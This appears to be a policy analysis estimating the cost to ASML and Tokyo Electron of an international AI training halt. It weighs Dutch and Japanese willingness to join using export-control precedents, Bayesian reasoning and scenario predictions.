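Sales of EUV and deposition tools would fall after a halt, though perhaps not at once. ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion in unfilled orders, more than a year's sales. This backlog would protect the company only if its customers still wanted the machines, and in 2023 many asked to delay delivery.

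Servicing income would last longest, since machines need maintenance for as long as they run. ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2025, a rise of 26 per cent. Part of that increase came from upgrades and heavier use of the machines, both of which would fall if factories had spare capacity.

### A scenario for ASML

The shortfall in chip orders depends on three assumptions: that AI chips make up half the output of EUV factories, that training and research account for 40 per cent of AI computing, and that running existing models replaces some of the lost demand. If it replaces half, the shortfall is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. The table applies this to the €11.6 billion of EUV machines ASML sold in 2025, with planned growth of 20 per cent.

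| Lost training demand replaced by running models | Shortfall in chip orders | Fall in EUV sales | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5% | 30% | €3.5 billion |
| 50% | 10% | 60% | €7.0 billion |
| 25% | 15% | 90% | €10.4 billion |
| None | 20% | 100% | €11.6 billion |

The first two rows seem the most likely, because AI companies want more chips than they can get and ASML expects to fall short of demand until 2028. A loss of €3.5 billion would take EUV sales back to about their level in 2024, when ASML made a profit of €7.6 billion. A loss of €7.0 billion would be more than a fifth of its total sales in 2025.

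The result also depends heavily on how much chipmakers had planned to grow. With planned growth of 30 per cent, shortfalls of 5 and 10 per cent would cost ASML €2.5 billion and €5.0 billion. With planned growth of 10 per cent, the same shortfalls would cost it €6.4 billion and €11.6 billion.

These are losses for one year. If the halt lowered chip orders once and they then grew at their previous rate, tool sales would recover the year after. A cap on chip output would reduce tool sales for as long as it lasted. If the US-Chinese council held growth at these factories to 8 per cent a year instead of 20, for example, EUV sales would stay about 60 per cent below plan.

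The scenario probably understates the cost of a halt that began in 2027. ASML now expects total sales of €44–45 billion for 2026, up from €32.7 billion in 2025. If EUV sales grow at the same rate, the likely range for the cost becomes €4.7 billion to €9.5 billion. The scenario also leaves out servicing, where a 10 per cent fall would add €0.8 billion, and the DUV machines that the same factories buy.

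### Tokyo Electron

The Japanese estimate is much rougher because Tokyo Electron sells tools for chips of every kind and has no single product as closely tied to advanced production as ASML's EUV machines. In the year to March 2024 it sold about ¥1.03 trillion of equipment and services outside China. If half of that depended on advanced chips and fell by the same 30 to 60 per cent, the company would lose about ¥155 billion to ¥310 billion a year. At ¥160 to the euro, that is €1.0 billion to €1.9 billion, or 8 to 17 per cent of its total sales.

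These sales figures predate most of the AI boom, so the real loss would probably be larger. Even the higher figure is only about 0.05 per cent of Japan's annual output of more than ¥600 trillion.

### The three costs side by side

The next table compares, for ASML only, the likely range of costs from a halt with the estimated cost of the 2023 controls and the sales at risk under the MATCH Act. Those sales are $9 billion, converted at $1.17 to the euro. In round figures for 2025, Dutch output was €1.2 trillion, exports of goods and services were €950 billion, and taxes and social contributions were €450 billion.

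| | 2023 controls | MATCH Act | Training halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales a year | €0.5–1.8 billion | Up to €7.7 billion | €3.5–7.0 billion |
| Compared with Dutch output | 0.04–0.15% | Up to 0.6% | 0.3–0.6% |
| Compared with Dutch exports | 0.05–0.2% | Up to 0.8% | 0.4–0.7% |
| Lost tax on profits | €0.05–0.17 billion | Up to €0.7 billion | €0.3–0.65 billion |
| Compared with Dutch tax revenue | 0.01–0.04% | Up to 0.16% | 0.07–0.14% |

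A halt would cost ASML several times as much as the 2023 controls did, but not clearly more than the MATCH Act would. The MATCH figure is based on 2026 sales, so it is fairer to compare it with the 2026 range for a halt, €4.7 billion to €9.5 billion, and it falls within that range.

A global halt would be worse for ASML than the table shows, because ASML could sell machines blocked from China to other buyers, while a halt would reduce demand from all its best customers at once. Staying out of the agreement would not help the Netherlands much, because the five largest users of AI computing are American companies, and their orders would fall whether or not the Dutch signed.

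Sales to China might offset some of the loss. If inspectors were already watching every large Chinese data centre, Washington would find it harder to justify blocking China from buying machines that make ordinary chips, and the MIRI draft leaves that trade unrestricted. But national export controls could remain, and Amodei wants to keep them even while the United States seeks China's cooperation on safety.

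Even €7.0 billion of lost sales would be small relative to the Dutch economy, and national output would fall by less than that because ASML buys many of its parts abroad. The loss would hurt the Eindhoven region much more. ASML has more than 44,000 employees worldwide and 5,100 suppliers, and the table leaves out lost wages and the income tax on them.

Two other losses are harder to estimate. ASML paid €1.3 billion in 2025 for about 11 per cent of Mistral AI, a French company that trains large models and could not train bigger ones under the draft treaty. The treaty would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, much of it on faster and more precise machines for making advanced chips. A research ban lasting decades could erode the Dutch technological lead more than a few years of lower sales would.

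Japan has a similar problem with its subsidised chipmaker, Rapidus. To make AI chips, Rapidus would need American and Chinese consent for its tools, even those it bought from Tokyo Electron.

### What a halt might give in return

Supporters of a halt think these sums are small compared with the danger. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 10 per cent, and argue that no government would accept that risk from any other technology. They also expect a halt to reduce the risks of war, misuse and mass unemployment. Backers of Plan A add that a slower pace would give governments time to make policy and keep power from concentrating in a few companies and countries.

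Suppose an AI disaster would destroy one year of Dutch output, or €1.2 trillion. A halt that cost toolmakers €7.0 billion a year would be worth it if it lowered the yearly chance of that disaster by about 0.6 percentage points. Anyone who takes a 10 per cent risk of extinction seriously, and thinks a halt would remove much of it, will find the halt clearly worth the cost to toolmakers.

Sceptics can accept the arithmetic but object that it counts ASML's lost sales and leaves out the benefits of the AI that a halt would prevent. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and believes that companies can build it safely. On that view, a long halt would harm Dutch and Japanese people mainly through years of worse medicine and slower growth. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty gives up useful AI, imposes costs on industry and creates some openings for authoritarian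 abuse, but they think racing ahead is worse.

Other critics doubt that such a deal could happen at all. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A relies on an American president quickly binding the country to a ten-year regime, even though private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. The MIRI draft acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

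Whether a halt is feasible matters to the Netherlands and Japan because they would lose money early, when chipmakers cancelled orders, and might gain little if the halt soon collapsed. The value of a short halt is disputed. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two spent on making AI safer could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

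## What the precedent predicts about a training halt

A halt could cost ASML several times as much as the 2023 controls did. The January 2023 decision is therefore a useful guide only where the conditions that made it acceptable would hold again. Six conditions mattered then, and a global halt like the one in the MIRI draft would keep some and reverse others.

| Condition | In 2023 | Under a global halt | Effect on acceptance |
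|---|---|---|---|
| US pressure | Threat of US rules on Dutch and Japanese machines | Strong if Washington backs the halt, reversed if it opposes it | Depends on Washington |
| Military rationale | Keeping advanced chips from China's forces | A danger to every country, with China inside the agreement | Unclear |
| Equal burdens | ASML and Nikon restricted together | No rival could backfill | Favours a halt |
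| Other customers | More orders than ASML could fill | Orders fall everywhere at once | Counts against it |
| Exceptions | Older machines and case-by-case licences | Depends on the text | Mostly counts against it |
| Fear of retaliation | China might punish them for joining | China would want them to join | Favours a halt |

### Pressure from Washington

The Netherlands agreed to limit its exports mainly because of American pressure. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) compare today's controls with COCOM, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. A former Biden administration official told them that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress", with US extraterritorial rules as "hammers in the background". The official is anonymous, but had worked for the government applying the pressure and so had little to gain from exaggerating it.

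Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain where such pressure comes from. A few hubs handle most of the traffic in the networks that carry money, information and goods. A government with legal authority over a hub, and the domestic institutions to use it, can watch what passes through the hub or cut others off from it. They call the first the panopticon effect and the second the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers. The United States could only monitor traffic on the internet, because it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off.

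AI training also has American hubs, since the largest users of AI computing are American companies. The US government could stop much of the world's large-scale training by acting at home, without Dutch or Japanese agreement. It would probably need a new law first, so for now its position resembles the internet case. If Congress passed that law, the Dutch and Japanese governments would face more pressure than they did in 2023. The same dependence on American defence and components would discourage them from joining a halt that the US opposed.

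American influence may also have weakened. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary on the MATCH Act, cites the president's remarks about Japan and recurring threats to invade a NATO ally. It concludes that domestic politics in the Netherlands and Japan now work against closer cooperation with the United States. The paper's political judgement deserves more weight than its legal one, because it claims that neither government can control goods outside the Wassenaar list, although both did so in 2023.

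### A danger that China would share

In 2023 the stated danger was that China's armed forces would use advanced chips. A halt that China joined would need a different justification, namely that very capable AI could harm every country, whoever built it.

Lind and Mastanduno treat perceived threats as one of the main influences on whether allies cooperate. Japan has a territorial dispute with China. The Netherlands faces no direct Chinese threat, and NATO worries about China largely because of its support for Russia. A danger from AI itself would not depend on distance, so the Dutch would have as much reason to fear it as the Japanese.

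That helps only if ministers believe in the danger. In 2020 the Dutch defence ministry could point to missile navigation and target recognition, which soldiers already understood. Ministers have no comparable experience of superintelligence, and experts disagree about the risk.

Japan would have a further motive to support a halt, because it fears China and a halt would restrain China too. But this motive would hold only if inspectors could catch cheating. If Tokyo thought that China could train large models in secret, it would see the halt as restraining only the countries that obeyed.

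### Competitors, customers and exceptions

A halt would remove a country's fear that a rival might take the business it had given up, because neither Nikon nor a South Korean toolmaker could sell machines to a chipmaker that had cancelled its expansion. A country outside the agreement might attract AI developers, but its toolmakers would gain little unless those developers built on a very large scale.

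The United States would also make the largest sacrifice, which matters for how far allies trust it. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, examined 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945. Usually one state leads while others are tempted to let it bear the burden alone. The leader tries to win them over with threats or side payments, and succeeds if they believe it will do what it says. Taking heavy losses or working through an international institution makes the leader more believable, because backing out would embarrass it. In her data, costly sanctions went together with high levels of cooperation. Her *Coercive Cooperation* also applies the argument in detail to four episodes, including the high-technology sanctions on the Soviet Union.

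On this account, the United States would be a much more persuasive leader if it had stopped its own AI companies than if it only told its allies what to stop selling. But Martin's data cover only sanctions that some state imposed, and she acknowledges that this may bias the results. The data omit measures that failed because no state would lead, and a training halt could easily become one of those. Sanctions also hurt a target outside the group, whereas members of a halt would restrain themselves.

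The lack of other customers is the strongest reason to expect resistance to a halt. ASML could resell blocked machines in 2023, but it would have few other buyers under a halt, so Dutch ministers could no longer tell parliament that the company expected no material effect.

Exceptions would also protect less than they did in 2023, when chipmakers still wanted the older machines that the Dutch list did not restrict. A treaty could likewise exempt tools for making ordinary chips, but no exemption would restore orders for AI chips that customers no longer wanted. The most important exceptions would determine how much AI companies could still train and whether they could keep adding computing power to run existing models.

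### Retaliation and parliaments

If China supported a halt, fear of Chinese retaliation would give other countries a reason to join. Lind and Mastanduno note that COCOM members quarrelled over the embargo even though the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 per cent of their trade. China is far more important to its trading partners and can withhold minerals, sanction companies or block mergers. *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that the United States now faces such methods itself.

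A treaty would be harder to adopt than the 2023 rules, which ministers issued on their own authority. The Dutch and Japanese parliaments would normally have to approve a treaty, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, leads a minority government. Opponents could therefore vote against a treaty, which they could not do with the 2023 rules.

### Japan and the Toshiba affair of 1987

An older case helps show how Japan responds when Washington accuses it of failing to control exports. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary, sold the Soviet Union eight large milling machines for cutting ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied computer controls and software. COCOM banned such sales, so both companies gave their governments false descriptions of the equipment, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). The machines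 allegedly helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track.

The Japanese government resisted until the affair became public. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's internal journal, gives the sequence. American officials presented intelligence to Tokyo in 1986, and Tokyo rejected it twice that year. Japan denied involvement again in early 1987, while Norway was starting a serious investigation. In April, after American press reports had stirred up Congress, Japan opened its own inquiry. By July, Japan had admitted the violations and revised its export procedures, and both houses of Congress had voted for sanctions.

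The reforms were substantial. Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied them about three years after the affair, reports that the trade ministry raised its export-licensing staff from 40 to 103 at a time of strict austerity. Parliament increased the maximum prison term from three years to five. A Tokyo court had ruled in 1969 that the ministry could restrict exports only for economic reasons, but the ministry had kept enforcing COCOM's rules anyway. Parliament's 1987 amendments let the ministry restrict exports to protect international peace and security, and Japan later based its 2023 controls on that legal ground.

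These changes cost Japan little. The heaviest penalty was a one-year ban on Toshiba Machine's exports to communist countries. King's College London puts the loss at over $100 million, or 12 per cent of the company's exports. The government was also enforcing a rule it had accepted decades earlier, against a company that had lied to it. Japan's quick compliance in 1987, like its decision in 2023, therefore doesn't show whether it would accept large sacrifices.

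By April 1988 congressional negotiators had agreed on a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine and on US government purchases from its parent company. Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, called it "deplorable" to add American sanctions to Japan's own punishment, and the government said it would ask President Reagan to veto the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. Japanese officials argued that stopping sensitive exports was their responsibility, not Congress's. The Dutch government makes almost the same argument about the MATCH Act.

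Japan had some support in Washington. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions, and a September 1987 document states that responsibility for reform "rests with allied governments" (Reagan Library, 1987). The allies also tried to satisfy Congress with a January 1988 agreement that tightened COCOM's enforcement but shortened its list of controlled goods (Tech Insider, *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*). Congress still passed the sanctions that August. Japan stayed in COCOM and kept its reforms, so its anger at a one-sided American law did not stop it from cooperating under shared rules.

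European governments had behaved similarly a few years earlier. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet pipeline project. Margaret Thatcher said that "we have been deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the embargo and fulfil their contracts, but they too remained in COCOM.

### How little two cases can settle

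A simple calculation shows how much we can learn from the chip controls about a government's willingness to make sacrifices. Suppose a government can be only one of two types, each with a probability of 50 per cent before we look at the evidence. A "willing" government would make large sacrifices for its security, while a "pressured" government would make only small ones, and only under pressure from an ally.

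A willing government would probably have accepted the 2023 controls, say with a probability of 0.9. A pressured one would probably have accepted them too, at 0.8. They differ more over the MATCH Act, which a willing government would resist with a probability of 0.3 and a pressured one with 0.8. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these probabilities for each piece of evidence:

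odds of "willing" = 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.8) × (0.3 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.42

Odds of 0.42 to 1 equal a probability of 0.42 ÷ 1.42, or about 30 per cent.

Nearly all of this change comes from the resistance. The 2023 acceptance alone raises the probability only from 50 to 53 per cent, because both kinds of government would have been likely to accept. The Dutch and Japanese decisions were not independent, since both governments were answering the same ally and watching each other. Even if they had been independent, and we judged the two governments together as one kind, their two acceptances would raise the probability only to 56 per cent. Ten such independent acceptances would raise it only to 76 per cent.

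Accepting a single expensive measure would be stronger evidence that a government is willing. If a willing government had a 70 per cent chance of accepting such a measure and a pressured one had a 10 per cent chance, one acceptance would raise the probability that the government is willing from 50 to 88 per cent. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government has yet accepted such a measure.

The 30 per cent figure applies only to the Netherlands. Japan's position on the MATCH Act is too poorly documented to count as resistance, so Japan's probability stays at 53 per cent.

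The numbers are invented, and changing them changes the answer considerably:

| Assumption | Probability that the government is "willing" |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 30% |
| A willing government would also probably resist the MATCH Act (0.7 instead of 0.3) | 50% |
| A pressured government was less likely to accept in 2023 (0.5 instead of 0.8) | 40% |
| Starting probability of 20% | 10% |
| Starting probability of 80% | 63% |

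The most important assumption about how each kind of government behaves, and the easiest to doubt, is that a willing government would probably accept the MATCH Act. Japan in 1988 and the Europeans during the pipeline dispute objected to American laws that overrode their own decisions, while continuing to apply controls they had agreed to. CSIS likewise describes the MATCH Act as a mandate rather than a partnership. If the probability that a willing government would object is 0.7 instead of 0.3, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the Dutch record provides almost no evidence either way.

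A third possibility is that a government would make large sacrifices under a shared treaty against a danger it believed in, but refuse to make them under another country's law. Like a pressured government, it would have accepted in 2023 and resisted in 2026, each with a probability of 0.8. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, the willing government ends at 17 per cent and the other two at 41 per cent each. No further evidence about one-sided American demands could separate those two, although only the government that would accept a treaty would make large sacrifices for a halt.

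The calculation also treats the two decisions as independent tests, but the first probably affected the second. The Dutch learned in October 2023 that accepting one American request did not prevent another. Their resistance in 2026 may reflect that experience more than a fixed limit on how much they will give up.

### What the four governments have said

The Dutch position on AI itself is better evidence about a training halt than any calculation from export controls. Mark Rutte rejected a "pause button" for AI on 16 June 2023, two weeks before his government published its rules on chipmaking tools. Hart van Nederland's *Rutte ziet niks in pauzeren ontwikkeling AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that progress cannot be stopped and that people should not want to stop it. He wanted to steer it in the right direction and work with industry on any new rules.

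His successors worry more about the risks. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reported on 17 September that Jetten wanted a group of European countries to move faster on international rules and supported a Dutch AI safety institute. Five days later the Dutch government published a joint call by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission, which Jetten also signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted mandatory testing before companies release a model. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would check compliance and convene governments when AI passed agreed thresholds. The signatories did not ask for a halt, though such a body could one day decide on one.

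When the question turned more directly to a ban on superintelligent AI, the Dutch cabinet saw no merit in one, according to Cedar News' *Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI* (2026), a short item of 26 October. But it acknowledged the concerns behind the idea and did not rule out that rapid development could lead to risks that disrupt society.

The Dutch government is also planning its spending on the assumption that AI will continue to advance. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a 28-page letter to parliament in which the digital economy minister, Willemijn Aerdts, wrote that AI will "largely determine our future". The cabinet wants to benefit from AI while depending less on foreign powers. It is putting €120 million into infrastructure, safety and support for smaller firms, according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts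 its own AI course with €120 million* (2026). A halt would be consistent with the programme's safety aims but would hinder much of the rest of it.

Japan did not sign the September call, but that is weak evidence of opposition. Britain did not sign either, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement. Japan's 2025 AI law, which promotes research and use and contains no penalties for companies, is better evidence of its priorities. Japan, like the Netherlands, would therefore have to change direction to support a halt.

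The United States and China did not sign the call either. CSIS describes the US administration's policy as AI "dominance", which includes exporting American chips, models and software together. Washington would have to abandon much of that strategy to lead a halt. China has an incentive that the other three lack. The MIRI draft would give it a veto over new tools for AI chip factories everywhere, after years in which Washington has decided what China may buy. But China is also building its own chip industry, and CSIS reports that since December 2025 it has required chip factories to source at least half of their equipment domestically. It would also have to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, which would be a large concession.

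### If the United States and China both back a halt

The Netherlands and Japan would probably both sign within a year (perhaps an 85 per cent chance), because orders for machines would fall even if they refused.

If f is the share of the loss that would happen regardless, the acceptance condition used earlier becomes:

c × (1 − f) < a + s

Suppose a halt would cost ASML €7.0 billion a year, and American and Chinese action alone would cause 90 per cent of that loss. Dutch agreement would then add only €0.7 billion to the loss. The Dutch could easily accept that in return for goodwill in Washington and Beijing, especially if they had some belief in the danger. They would concentrate on the treaty's terms, above all on who approved ASML's exports.

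The prediction would be proved wrong if either government still refused to sign a year after the United States and China had begun enforcing the halt at home. Signing would not show that either country was willing to bear a large cost, because most of the cost would have come before it signed.

### If the United States backs it without China

If the United States stopped its own companies from training while Chinese developers continued, it would want to slow the Chinese developers by other means. It would then probably ask allies for both limits on training and something like the MATCH Act. ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose their Chinese customers at the same time as they lost orders for advanced machines, and China would have a reason to retaliate.

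Both governments would probably accept limits on training at home, where few companies train very large models. They would resist a near-total ban on sales to China until American rules looked almost certain. Japan might agree earlier and say less about it, as it did in 2023, but it would also worry more about Chinese AI overtaking everyone else's.

Instead of refusing, a reluctant Netherlands could sign and then issue generous licences. Van Veen lists foot-dragging and under-implementation among the ways small states deal with powerful ones. Negotiations would also be slow on the American side, because the export control bureau has lost many of the experts who conducted earlier talks, according to CSIS.

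This prediction deserves less confidence, perhaps 60 per cent. It would be wrong if either government ended nearly all sales and servicing of chipmaking tools in China within six months of the request, before any American rule took effect and without payment. The record so far contains no acceptance that expensive.

### If the United States is opposed or divided

In the scenario closest to the present situation, neither government would impose a binding halt, although the Netherlands would keep supporting tests, common standards and perhaps an international body. This prediction warrants about 95 per cent confidence.

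The Netherlands could act alone. ASML, the only seller of EUV machines, is a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense, and a Dutch minister can refuse its export licences. Refusing them for Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could slow the growth of AI computing within a few years. But ASML would lose its best customers, and the Netherlands would provoke the ally it depends on for defence, for a policy its own cabinet has rejected.

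The prediction would be wrong if, while Washington still opposed a halt, either country legally capped the size of training runs or the Dutch withheld EUV licences from allied chipmakers to slow AI. Either step would be stronger evidence of willingness to make sacrifices than everything both governments have done since 2019.

### If a halt comes with compensation and exceptions

Exceptions and control over licences mattered more than money in 2023. Compensation would matter more in a halt because ASML could not sell the machines from cancelled orders to other buyers. At its 2024 gross margin, losing €3.5 billion to €7.0 billion in sales would cost the company about €1.8 billion to €3.6 billion a year in profit before overheads. Governments could afford to replace that profit, especially if they shared the cost.

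The more useful exceptions would let ASML and Tokyo Electron sell tools for ordinary chips in China, maintain existing machines everywhere and continue most of their research. Giving the Dutch a seat on the body that approved tool sales would address the complaint about sovereignty. These promises would have to be public and binding. Martin's argument about credibility applies because the exemption Washington offered its allies took more than two years to arrive.

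With American backing, such an offer would probably persuade both countries to join within a year even if China stayed out, though this is less certain for Japan, which fears Chinese AI. Without American backing, it would change little, because no other country could make up for the damage to the alliance. This prediction would be wrong if Washington backed a halt, offered to replace ASML's lost profit and left licensing decisions to the Dutch government, and the Dutch still refused for a year. That would mean they object to stopping AI itself, which the cabinet's answer in October suggests may be the case.
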